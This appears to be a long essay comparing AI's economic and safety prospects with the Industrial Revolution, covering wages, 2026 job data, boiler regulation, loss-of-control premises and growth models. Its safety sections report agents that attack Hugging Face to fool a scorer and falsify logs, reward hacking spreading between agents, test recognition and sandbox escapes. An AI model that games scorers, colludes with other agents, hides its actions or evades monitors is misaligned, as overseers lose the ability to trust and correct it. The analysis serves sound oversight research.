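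In December 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, published *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, a commentary against people who cite Engels' pause as a reason to slow AI down. It points to war debt, poor harvests and low productivity growth, and to research that finds large material gains after 1820. ITIF is right that historians contest the pause, but it misreports growth in labour productivity as about 0.8% a year by 1860. That number is the top of Crafts's range for total factor productivity, and his figure for output per worker is 0.92%. The larger weakness is that the commentary deals only with average workers, so nothing in it contradicts the weavers' losses.

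### Harm to the people alive at the time

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology, which their critics usually dispute, but still makes a gloomy forecast. It argues that farming and industry each harmed most of the people they immediately affected and mainly benefited later generations. Early farmers ate worse and caught more diseases than foragers, and industrial towns filled with smoke and sickness. Vaccines, sanitation and washing machines helped people from the start. The essay's explanation is that these do good directly, whereas technologies that change production or coordination tend to benefit the powerful first.

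The essay's evidence is weaker than its argument. The author admits that its longer list of harmful transitions came from ChatGPT, which listed mostly benefits until it was asked a leading question. The essay also puts over a third of the British population in factories in 1840, but Crafts reports that textiles, metals and machine-making, the industries most people associate with factories, accounted for 13.4% of employment in 1851. It is therefore doubtful that industrialisation harmed "the vast majority", at least in wages.

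Wage figures omit much of the harm to workers, though. Acemoglu and Johnson cite a part of Manchester where 7,095 people shared 33 privies, and death rates in the fast-growing textile towns rose from the 1820s. Hundreds of thousands of weavers lost most of their income, and those who moved to factories gave up control over their hours. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution therefore predicts that AI will do lasting damage to a large minority of workers, even if their grandchildren benefit.

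AI could harm workers less than industrialisation did. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Acemoglu and Johnson think this is a large part of why workers gained so little. Workers in today's democracies can bargain collectively, and they can vote for unemployment insurance or a tax on AI profits.

A trade's decline does more harm to its existing workers when it is fast. If people stay in a trade for forty years, a trade that stops recruiting loses half its members to retirement in twenty years, but only an eighth in five. A slow decline can therefore fall mostly on young people, who choose other work, while a fast one forces employers to dismiss people in mid-career. The essay suggests that AI's harmful period might be very short, since the harmful period of farming lasted ten thousand years and that of industry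 about a hundred. However, two cases are too few to establish a trend, and even a short period could do terrible harm.

### How new tasks bring work back

British wages did eventually rise with output. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have a model of why machines sometimes lower wages and sometimes raise them. In the model, firms divide production into tasks and give each task to people or to machines. When a machine takes over a task, firms need less labour (the displacement effect). Production also becomes cheaper, so customers can buy more, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. Finally, firms create new tasks in which people have the advantage. Kishtainy's examples include the work of telephone operators and software designers. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this creation of tasks the reinstatement effect and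 show that in their model it always raises both labour demand and labour's share of income.

A small invented economy shows how the effects combine. It has 100 workers and 100 tasks, and its output is worth £5 million a year. Customers spend the same amount on every task, so labour's share of income equals people's share of the tasks:

average wage = people's share of tasks × output ÷ number of workers

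| Stage | All tasks | People's tasks | People's share | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 60 | 60% | £5.0m | £30,000 |
| Machines take over 20 tasks | 100 | 40 | 40% | £6.0m | £24,000 |
| People gain 40 new tasks | 140 | 80 | 57.1% | £7.5m | £42,900 |
| AI does the 40 new tasks instead | 140 | 40 | 28.6% | £9.0m | £25,700 |

When machines take over 20 tasks, output rises by a fifth but wages fall by a fifth, to £24,000. Output would have had to rise by half to keep wages from falling. The new tasks then raise wages to 43% above their starting point. If those tasks take thirty years to appear, many people will spend most of their careers on the lower wage.

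In the last row, AI takes the new tasks as soon as they exist. Output is higher than ever because AI does them more cheaply, but the average wage is 14% below where it began. Growth could return the wage to its starting level if output reached £10.5 million. If AI then took over 30 of people's remaining 40 tasks, output would have to reach £42 million, more than eight times the starting figure. If AI did every task, no amount of output would restore the wage.

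Historians disagree about when new tasks arrived in Britain. Acemoglu and Johnson think they were not widespread until after 1850, which fits the late recovery in wages. Crafts dates them earlier, citing the growth of lower-middle-class occupations from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth in the three decades before 2019 partly to less reinstatement (the creation of new tasks for workers), so the mechanism behind the optimistic forecast was already weakening before ChatGPT.

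### If AI can do the new tasks too

The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery didn't reduce the demand for labour. By 1821 he had changed his mind, probably because of the weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson quote a letter from that year in which he accepts that if machines could do all of labour's work, there would be no demand for labour.

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. Railways had given horses more work, hauling goods to and from stations. Then tractors and lorries took over nearly all the work horses did for farmers and carters. American farms had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Workers can learn new tasks and horses can't, which is the usual objection to the comparison. But this protects wages only for as long as workers can learn the new tasks before AI can do them more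 cheaply.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh formalised the argument in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines master ever more complex ones. If there is no limit to how complex human work can be, and automation advances slowly enough, people always have tasks left and wages can rise indefinitely. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, if automation advances faster than investment and too many people compete for the remaining tasks. That resembles Allen's account of Engels' pause, in which workers had to wait for investment to catch up. After full automation, waiting would not help, because more investment would only add machines that do the same work as people.

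One reply is that customers will still want human workers. In Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, Korinek suggests that psychotherapists, childcare providers and religious counsellors may keep their work because machines don't satisfy a human need. Kishtainy adds that much of the economy is physical, and that AI would have to learn to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe toddlers before it could take over completely. He cites tests by the economist William Nordhaus, who found that most of the conditions for such a takeover were far from met. The point about eggs and haircuts will stop holding once robots improve, but parents may prefer a person to look after their toddler even if a robot is competent. These jobs also depend on customers who can pay. Displaced office workers can't support each other as therapists unless money comes in from elsewhere, such as the owners of AI or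 the state.

Another reply relies on comparative advantage, a principle that also comes from Ricardo. Suppose AI can translate 100 pages or prepare 20 tax returns with an hour of computing, while a person can translate one page or prepare one return in an hour. AI is better at both, but it gives up five translated pages for each return it prepares, while a person gives up only one. If computing is scarce, it makes sense to use AI for translation and leave tax returns to people.

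Comparative advantage guarantees that people have something useful to do, but it doesn't set a minimum for their pay. Nobody will pay a person more to do a tax return than it costs to have AI do it. Suppose a person does one return an hour and AI does 20. If an hour of computing costs £400, the person can earn at most £20 an hour. If computing falls to £40 an hour, the most they can earn is £2. Horses also had a comparative advantage in something, but their work came to be worth less than their feed. The argument from comparative advantage therefore depends on the forecast that computing will stay expensive. Heavy demand for data centres makes that plausible for some years, but I don't think economics guarantees it.

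### The labour market by late 2026

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could affect. The paper finds no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% after November 2022 in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. The paper finds no comparable gap among older workers.

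Employment of young people fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, and there were few dismissals. The fall is largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it as an aid. Base pay has hardly changed, so a forecaster who tracked only wages would miss the fall in employment. The weavers saw the reverse, as their pay collapsed while their numbers grew.

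The data can't establish that AI caused the 19% gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that it did. Part of the gap opened before ChatGPT's release, it shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. AI is still a plausible cause, because exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and the gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

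Danish records allow a sharper test, because they link individual workers to their employers' use of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven highly exposed occupations, then compared the earnings and hours of chatbot users with those of non-users. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Denmark had the same fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but firms that encouraged chatbots accounted for no more of it than other firms did.

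That result counts against the simplest explanation, that a firm buys AI and stops hiring graduates. AI could still be reducing hiring if every employer hesitates to recruit because AI may soon do the work, since adopters and non-adopters would then look alike. The data also end in December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found early signs of reinstatement. About 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, at workplaces where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, compared with about 17% where the employer promoted them. AI therefore creates work for people, but it is unclear whether people will keep that work once AI can check its own output. In Norway, where 35% of workers used generative AI in 2025, researchers found only a slight effect on people starting their careers. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing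 young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that the effect was too small to be statistically significant, which does not rule out an effect.

The bank Goldman Sachs counts layoffs that companies blame on AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, puts the total at 208,000, against 319,000 additional construction jobs from building data centres. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, dates the count from May 2023 and gives about 1,200 for October 2026. The average is roughly 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count could be too high, since companies look better blaming AI than weak sales. It could also be far too low, because it leaves out people whom firms decided not to hire, and reduced hiring is where the payroll data show the change. Some of the construction jobs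 will disappear when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off marketing staff will have taken them.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers who lose their jobs take about five weeks longer to find a new one, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most. According to the article, Goldman sees the same lasting harm as in the technological disruptions of the past forty years.

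US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's report on the jobs figures. A rate that low rules out mass unemployment from AI so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next few years. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research by the bank's economist Joseph Briggs, who finds that companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers replaced by automation. If they do so again, the effect of AI on jobs will stay largely hidden until the next recession, when displaced workers will find it hardest to get new jobs.

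## Whether AI agents can be controlled as machines were

The comparison with industrialisation also implies that people will stay in control of AI. People stayed in control of steam and electricity, but both technologies killed many people before becoming reasonably safe. How far this history applies to AI agents depends on which safety methods worked and what engineers could assume about the machines.

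### Exploding boilers

A steam boiler bursts when the pressure inside exceeds what its shell can bear. Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. Early in the nineteenth century, engineers such as Richard Trevithick used pressures above 30 pounds, which made engines economical but much more dangerous. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes owners who didn't understand their new equipment and hired attendants who understood it no better. Some attendants put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. One factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

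| Decade | Recorded explosions in Britain | Recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–09 | 2 | 3 |
| 1820–29 | 13 | 28 |
| 1840–49 | 104 | 209 |
| 1850–59 | 248 | 486 |
| 1860–69 | 483 | 710 |

Between about 1840 and 1869, deaths rose faster than the horsepower of Britain's stationary engines. However, the early figures are almost certainly too low, and Britain was using far more steam by the end of the period.

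Public alarm about boiler explosions was slow to bring about inspection. When an explosion killed someone, a coroner's jury with no engineering knowledge usually returned a verdict of accidental death. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and 271 steam users founded an association in Manchester to inspect its members' boilers, partly to give the government no excuse to do it. The inspectors could only advise. By 1870 private inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers. The chairman of one insurance company knew of defective boilers that stayed in use after his company refused to cover them, sometimes with disastrous results. Parliament didn't act until 1882, and then it provided only for official inquiries after explosions.

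By that time boilers were already killing fewer people. Deaths averaged 71 a year in the 1860s and 33 a year from 1881 to 1885, although Britain had many more boilers by then. Bartrip finds the fall hard to explain. Manufacturers had replaced wrought iron with stronger mild steel and improved their construction methods. Private inspection, better medical care, more careful managers and a new law on employers' liability may also have helped. Government inspection played no part, because the government did not inspect boilers during this period.

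Engineers made boilers safer without much compulsion, which could be a reason for optimism about AI. But deaths began to fall only about seventy years after high-pressure boilers arrived. By the end of 1869, Britain had recorded 904 boiler explosions and 1,565 deaths.

### Two steamboat laws

American steamboats offer a better test of regulation, because Congress passed two different laws about their boilers. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, compared the number of explosions each year with the distance people travelled on the western rivers. The law of 1838 required inspections twice a year but set no criteria for them. Inspectors were paid for this work only by the boat owners, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The law had no measurable effect on safety.

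The law of 1852 created a federal inspection service. Every year an inspector had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level. Boats also needed a safety valve in a locked case to prevent tampering. Explosions per million person-miles averaged 0.0082 from 1848 to 1852 and 0.0023 from 1853 to 1860, a fall of about 70%.

Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, since the rate in the five years to 1852 was already more than 80% below that of the late 1820s. Langlois and colleagues extend the earlier trend to estimate that, without the law, there would have been 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles in 1853, compared with an actual 0.0022. By 1860 the gap had narrowed to 0.0037 against 0.0022, so the law may mainly have sped up improvements that would have come without it.

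Research helped too. In the 1830s the Treasury paid for experiments in which a team from the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia blew up boilers in a quarry. The team disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. Few people on the rivers heard about the findings until 1849, when the government printed 10,000 copies of a new report that summarised them. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have done more for safety than the regulations did.

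### Live wires

Insurers acted early on electricity. New York's fire underwriters published rules for safe wiring in 1881, and insurers charged less for buildings that complied. But the city's overhead cables kept killing people, and newspapers spread the alarm. In the winter of 1889, the authorities had much of the electrical network switched off while workers moved cables underground, so New Yorkers relied largely on gas and candles for light at the new year.

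Electric companies went to court to resist the rules. Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, used the deaths to argue for a ban on the alternating current his competitors sold. Burying high-voltage cables made both kinds of current safer. Accidents can therefore create pressure for regulation without showing which rules would help, and companies will propose rules that serve their own interests.

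New York could switch off much of its electricity in 1889 because it still had gas lamps. Doing the same in a modern city would be almost unbearable. People's ability to stop a technology depends both on the technology itself and on whether they can manage without it.

### What engineers could rely on

Boiler explosions were impossible to overlook, and they killed only people nearby, so everyone else could learn from them. This is how Britain could have 904 explosions and still end up with safe boilers. Explosions were also largely independent, since one in Halifax did not affect boilers in Leeds, and this made boilers insurable.

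The pressure test also relied on a more basic fact, that a boiler behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present. If it holds at 150 pounds in a test, it will hold at 100 pounds the next day, unless it wears out or someone damages it. Owners and attendants did react to inspection, which is why Congress required locked valves, but inspectors had to outwit only other people.

*Steam coming out of your subroutines?* quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who sees parallels between the early development of high-pressure steam engines and software engineering. Her comparison works well for ordinary programs, which generally follow the same instructions in testing and in use. AI agents are software too, but their developers train them instead of writing out what they should do, which makes their behaviour much harder to check.

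### The argument that agents are different

The argument for expecting a loss of control has five premises:

1. An AI agent pursues a goal and chooses its own means.
2. Training can give an agent a goal that nobody intended, because developers reward what they can measure, and this is rarely exactly what they want.
3. Copies of one model share its flaws, so thousands of agents can fail in the same way at the same time.
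4. An agent that recognises a test can behave well in it and differently elsewhere.
5. A capable enough agent could stop people from correcting it, and would have a reason to, since it is less likely to achieve its goal if someone changes it or shuts it down.

If all five premises are true, a developer could test an agent, find nothing wrong, deploy copies of it everywhere, and discover the flaw only when it was too late to fix. Someone who rejects only the last premise can still expect accidents, some very expensive, but not a permanent loss of control.

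Shared flaws change the pattern of failures. If each of 1,000 boilers has an independent 1% chance of bursting in a year, about ten will burst, and engineers can learn from the pieces. Now suppose that 1,000 agents are copies of one model, and that there is a 1% chance the model has a flaw that makes them all fail that year. The expected number of failures is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of having no failures to learn from and a 1% chance of having a thousand.

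The effect of recognising tests can also be put into numbers. Suppose an agent misbehaves in a share p of real situations but never in a test that it recognises, and it recognises a share r of tests. The rate of misbehaviour that testers observe is then

observed rate = (1 − r) × p

If an agent misbehaves 5% of the time in ordinary use, but never in tests it recognises, the results depend on how many tests it recognises. If it recognises none, the chance that 100 tests show no misbehaviour is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it recognises 96% of them, the observed rate falls to 0.2% and that chance rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. Running more tests helps only if some are realistic enough that the agent mistakes them for ordinary use.

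### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, and the agents given these began looking for ways to cheat.

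An unauthorised message board appeared on 8 July. About 1,200 agents found one another through it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

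The incident is strong evidence for the first two premises. OpenAI wanted agents that were good at its exercises, but the agents it got would attack another company for a better score. The incident also shows that copies can cooperate as well as fail together. Some agents risked their own scores on experiments to get information for the others, and the group achieved things that no agent could have managed alone. The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined.

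The last premise gets much less support. The attack wound down on 12 July after many of the agents' runs had ended, and METR published its findings within seven weeks. The agents were also wrong about something important to their plan, since they used elaborate deception to pass a check that OpenAI had never put in place. The failure was serious, but people survived it, discovered it and could investigate it.

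The incident was harder to investigate than a boiler explosion. METR had so much text to read that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, and it acknowledges that its data missed a small part of the activity. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. That worry makes sense if later agents are better at hiding what they do. Otherwise, there will be more warnings, and the history of boilers will be a better guide.

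### How cheating spreads

The agents at OpenAI might have been unusual, since many had impossible tasks and they met by accident. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested more directly whether bad behaviour passes from one agent to another, in an experiment with about 20,000 agents. It gave them programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

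Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that saw one of these cheats went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

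A developer that tested these models one at a time would have thought them fairly honest. Nobody had to test boilers in groups, but testing a single agent is a poor guide to how agents will behave in a team, even if the agent does not detect the test.

Vaid's results also suggest ways engineers could reduce cheating. One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The flaw is therefore not common to all agents, although Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. Warnings from honest agents also helped. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted, and 82% still cheated in that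 case.

Agents didn't always keep breaking the rules. Within one conversation, agents that saw a cheat accepted were more likely to break the rules on the next problem too, but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem. The experiments all used programming tasks with one kind of fault, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

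### Whether tests still work

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Pressure tests, visits by inspectors and official inquiries were the rough counterparts for steam power.

Monitoring usually means having one AI system read another's actions and the text in which it reasons about what to do next. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that alignment is not solved, so a great deal depends on this kind of oversight. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

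One problem is that AI agents may recognise when they are being tested. In a test by AISI, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't mean it behaved better as a result, and a model might be equally suspicious in ordinary use. The 96% figure therefore supports only part of the fourth premise and can't be used directly as r in the formula above. But testers can no longer assume, as a boiler inspector could, that the test doesn't affect what they are testing.

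### Signs that ordinary engineering helps

Engineers have already made large improvements to agents. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain them, and counts how often they use files or credentials from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rate fell by more than nine-tenths between two versions of one model, whereas deaths from boilers took decades to fall by half.

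The same model's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, describes the general pattern, in which models may be getting safer but harder to monitor. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is good evidence of progress, since that evidence would be worthless only if suspicion accounted for nearly all of the fall. It is weaker evidence about the remaining 3.1% and about how the model behaves when unobserved.

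AISI had an accident of its own when agents with internet access, during one of its cyber tests, took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. AISI reported the incident in August and could resume most of its testing around the start of October. Britain responded much more slowly to exploding boilers.

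Investigation is also improving, though it still depends on companies' goodwill. OpenAI invited METR to investigate and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR now wants independent inquiries into the root causes of such incidents. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would reliably fix it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says this could take weeks or months. Parliament gave the Board of Trade the power to hold inquiries into boiler explosions in 1882, and an equivalent power for AI could be created without an eighty-year wait.

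### Losing influence without a revolt

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose control of AI without any agent disobeying. Economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions can neglect people with fewer consequences. A company that leaves decisions to AI may outcompete one that insists on human judgement. A government that raises most of its money from AI has less reason to worry about what its citizens want. Even if each step is legal, popular and profitable, people could end up no longer controlling their society.

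Industrialisation offers little reassurance that AI agents can be controlled, because it left institutions dependent on people. Factories needed operators and armies needed recruits, which gave ordinary people bargaining power even when they couldn't vote. New York's dark streets in 1889 also suggest that people can have a working off switch and be unable to use it without unacceptable consequences.

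One objection is that people don't need to be economically useful to have power. Pensioners produce little but do well in most democracies because they vote. Owners of property can also live on its income without working. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if voting and property rights weaken over time, perhaps because AI systems shape what voters believe or because officials rely on AI to draft and enforce the law. No incident so far has come close to testing this. The closest evidence is small-scale, such as the software firm where people increasingly approved changes without comment once AI was writing much of the code. They could still have rejected changes, but they were exercising less judgement.

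### A tool, a brittle machine or a second species

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as an autonomous rival and criticise both utopians and doomsayers for treating it as something close to a separate species. They place control mainly with people and organisations, and regard superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, as an incoherent idea. If they are right, the fifth premise fails. Keeping control would then take a lot of familiar work, such as limiting what a system can reach, recording what it does and keeping a way to switch it off, but no technical breakthrough.

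The break-in at Hugging Face partly fits this view. The agents could communicate because they shared software that wasn't designed to keep its users apart, which is an ordinary security mistake with an ordinary remedy. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on organisations using the control they have, and OpenAI, with more money and expertise than almost anyone, failed to isolate agents on its own computers. The argument also depends on people being able to see what agents are doing. If AISI is right that this is becoming harder, keeping control may eventually require the breakthrough that Narayanan and Kapoor consider unnecessary.

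Daron Acemoglu, whose model of tasks and wages was discussed earlier, thinks the danger comes from "distorted intelligence". In his view, people confuse intelligence with goal-driven, autonomous behaviour, which plants and insects also show. He suspects that the agents behind the recent incidents were following measures of success that nobody could fully specify. He doesn't think AI is rapidly approaching superintelligence, and sees it as a brittle system that will malfunction more often as people demand more from it.

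Acemoglu therefore accepts something like the second premise and doubts the fifth. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, replies that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that people in AI safety have always feared this combination. Gans seems right about the logic. A system that pursues the wrong measure becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, and calling it distorted doesn't show that its capabilities will stop growing.

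The comparison with a rival species, popular among people who expect the worst, is also only an analogy. The researcher Matthew Barnett complains that people choose such analogies for the impression they make. Someone who compares training an AI to raising a chimpanzee, which might attack its owner as an adult, could have picked a golden retriever instead. Barnett expects people to train AI systems on human data, inspect them, select the ones they like and give them roles that humans used to fill. No animal species came about that way. One critic reasonably answered that Barnett's own picture was also an intuition about systems that don't exist yet.

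A forecaster who accepts Barnett's point should give less weight to what happened when more capable species met less capable ones, but that alone doesn't justify giving more weight to the comparison with steam engines. The five premises don't depend on either comparison, and researchers can test most of them on real agents. As of late 2026, the first two have strong support, the third has a good deal, the fourth has some, and the fifth remains mostly a prediction about agents more capable than today's.

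### What a mistake costs

Acemoglu would respond to the danger with what Gans calls "walls on use", confining AI to safe domains and treating it more like a laboratory pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans objects that such walls would have kept most people from using AI and would leave experiments to a privileged few. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as societies do with flawed people. Steam and electricity developed that way. But this approach only works if people can recover from the mistakes, and a flawed AI, unlike a flawed person, can be copied a million times.

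A simple calculation shows what the disagreement is about. Let p be the chance that AI causes a disaster if nobody restricts it, L the loss from that disaster, e the share of the risk that restrictions would remove, and C the cost of the restrictions. They are worth having if

p × e × L > C

Suppose restrictions reduce benefits by 2 units. The next table gives the lowest value of p that would justify them. A loss of 100 stands for a terrible disaster from which people recover, and a loss of 1,000 for one they don't survive.

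| Effect of restrictions on the risk | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove half of it | 4% | 0.4% |
| Remove a tenth of it | 20% | 2% |
| Remove none, or add to it | Never justified | Never justified |

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience fits the lower rows. Restrictions that leave AI in the hands of a few companies might remove little risk, or even add to it, because one failure would then affect everyone and fewer people would have the tools to respond. If AI is a normal technology, the loss from restrictions could be much higher than 2, since the world would forgo many benefits for nothing. Resilience helps against hackers, accidents and bad luck of every kind, whichever view of AI is right.

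The case for precaution relies on the right-hand column. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and the median experienced forecaster put it at 0.38%. If restrictions halve the risk, the threshold for justifying them is 0.4%, which the expert's figure easily exceeds and the forecaster's just misses. Resilience doesn't help against a disaster that leaves nobody to recover. Governments can also lift restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary, though they don't always give up powers they have gained.

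A weakness of precaution is that a large enough potential loss can justify almost any measure, however unlikely the loss. With a loss of a million, a chance of one in 250,000 would be enough to justify restrictions that halve the risk. Nobody can estimate such a small chance, so the calculation alone can't justify drastic measures. Someone also has to show that the danger is plausible and that the measures would reduce it.

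Limited measures need much less justification. AISI's pause on its riskiest tests lasted only weeks. If a measure like that causes a hundredth of the loss that broad restrictions would, or 0.02 units, and removes only a tenth of the risk, it is worthwhile against a loss of 100 whenever p is above 0.2%. Both the expert and the forecaster would accept it, and so could someone who thinks people would survive any disaster.

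## Whether AI could speed up its own development

The faster AI improves, the less time people have to notice and correct a mistake, and forecasters can use the Industrial Revolution to support opposite predictions of that speed. They can group it with electricity and computing as an example of gradual change, in which a new technology takes decades to raise productivity and growth stays at a few per cent a year. They can also group it with the start of farming, as one of two occasions when the world economy moved to a much faster rate of growth, and AI could bring another. The reference class problem arises here too, because forecasters who agree on every date and figure can still choose different groups.

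### Growth modes

The best-known version of the second classification comes from Robin Hanson. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, fits three growth modes to estimates of world output over two million years. In the version he prefers, they have these doubling times:

| Growth mode | Time for the world economy to double | Speed compared with the mode before |
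|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times as fast |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times as fast |

If the next growth mode is faster than industry by either of the same two factors, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson admits this sounds fantastic, but adds that similar predictions before the earlier transitions would have too.

The narrow range is misleading. Hanson also fitted a version that adds the modes together, and it fits the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%). That version splits industry into two modes and puts the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. His dates for the next mode are just as uncertain. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, and both years had passed by the time he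 revised the paper. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

Recent growth has also been slower than Hanson's preferred version implies. By its formula, the world economy should have been doubling about every 13 years by 2020, partway through a slow transition to doubling every 6.3 years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) gives 19 years for the doubling that ended in 2019.

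Roodman's own model has no separate modes. It makes the growth rate depend on the size of the world economy, y:

growth rate = s × y^B

Growth is steady if B is zero and speeds up as the economy gets larger if B is above zero. Roodman estimates from data since 10,000 BCE that B is about 0.55. Each doubling of the economy then raises the growth rate by 46% and shortens the next doubling by about a third. After a doubling that took 19 years, the next three would take about 13, 9 and 6 years. Infinitely many doublings would fit into the following 41 years or so, and output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model, which includes random shocks, gives a median date of 2047.

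Output can't become infinite, and Roodman doesn't expect it to. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and could speed up greatly or collapse. In 1960 three scientists fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth has been slowing for decades.

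### Why growth stopped accelerating

Tom Davidson, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), argues that economic growth accelerated for most of history because more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. He argues that this loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown by about 2% a year, with no sign of acceleration.

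The figures Davidson uses show how sharp the break was. World growth took about 6,400 years to go from first passing 0.03% a year to first passing 0.3%, and about 500 more to pass 3%. If the interval had shrunk by the same factor again, growth would have reached 30% a year in the 1940s.

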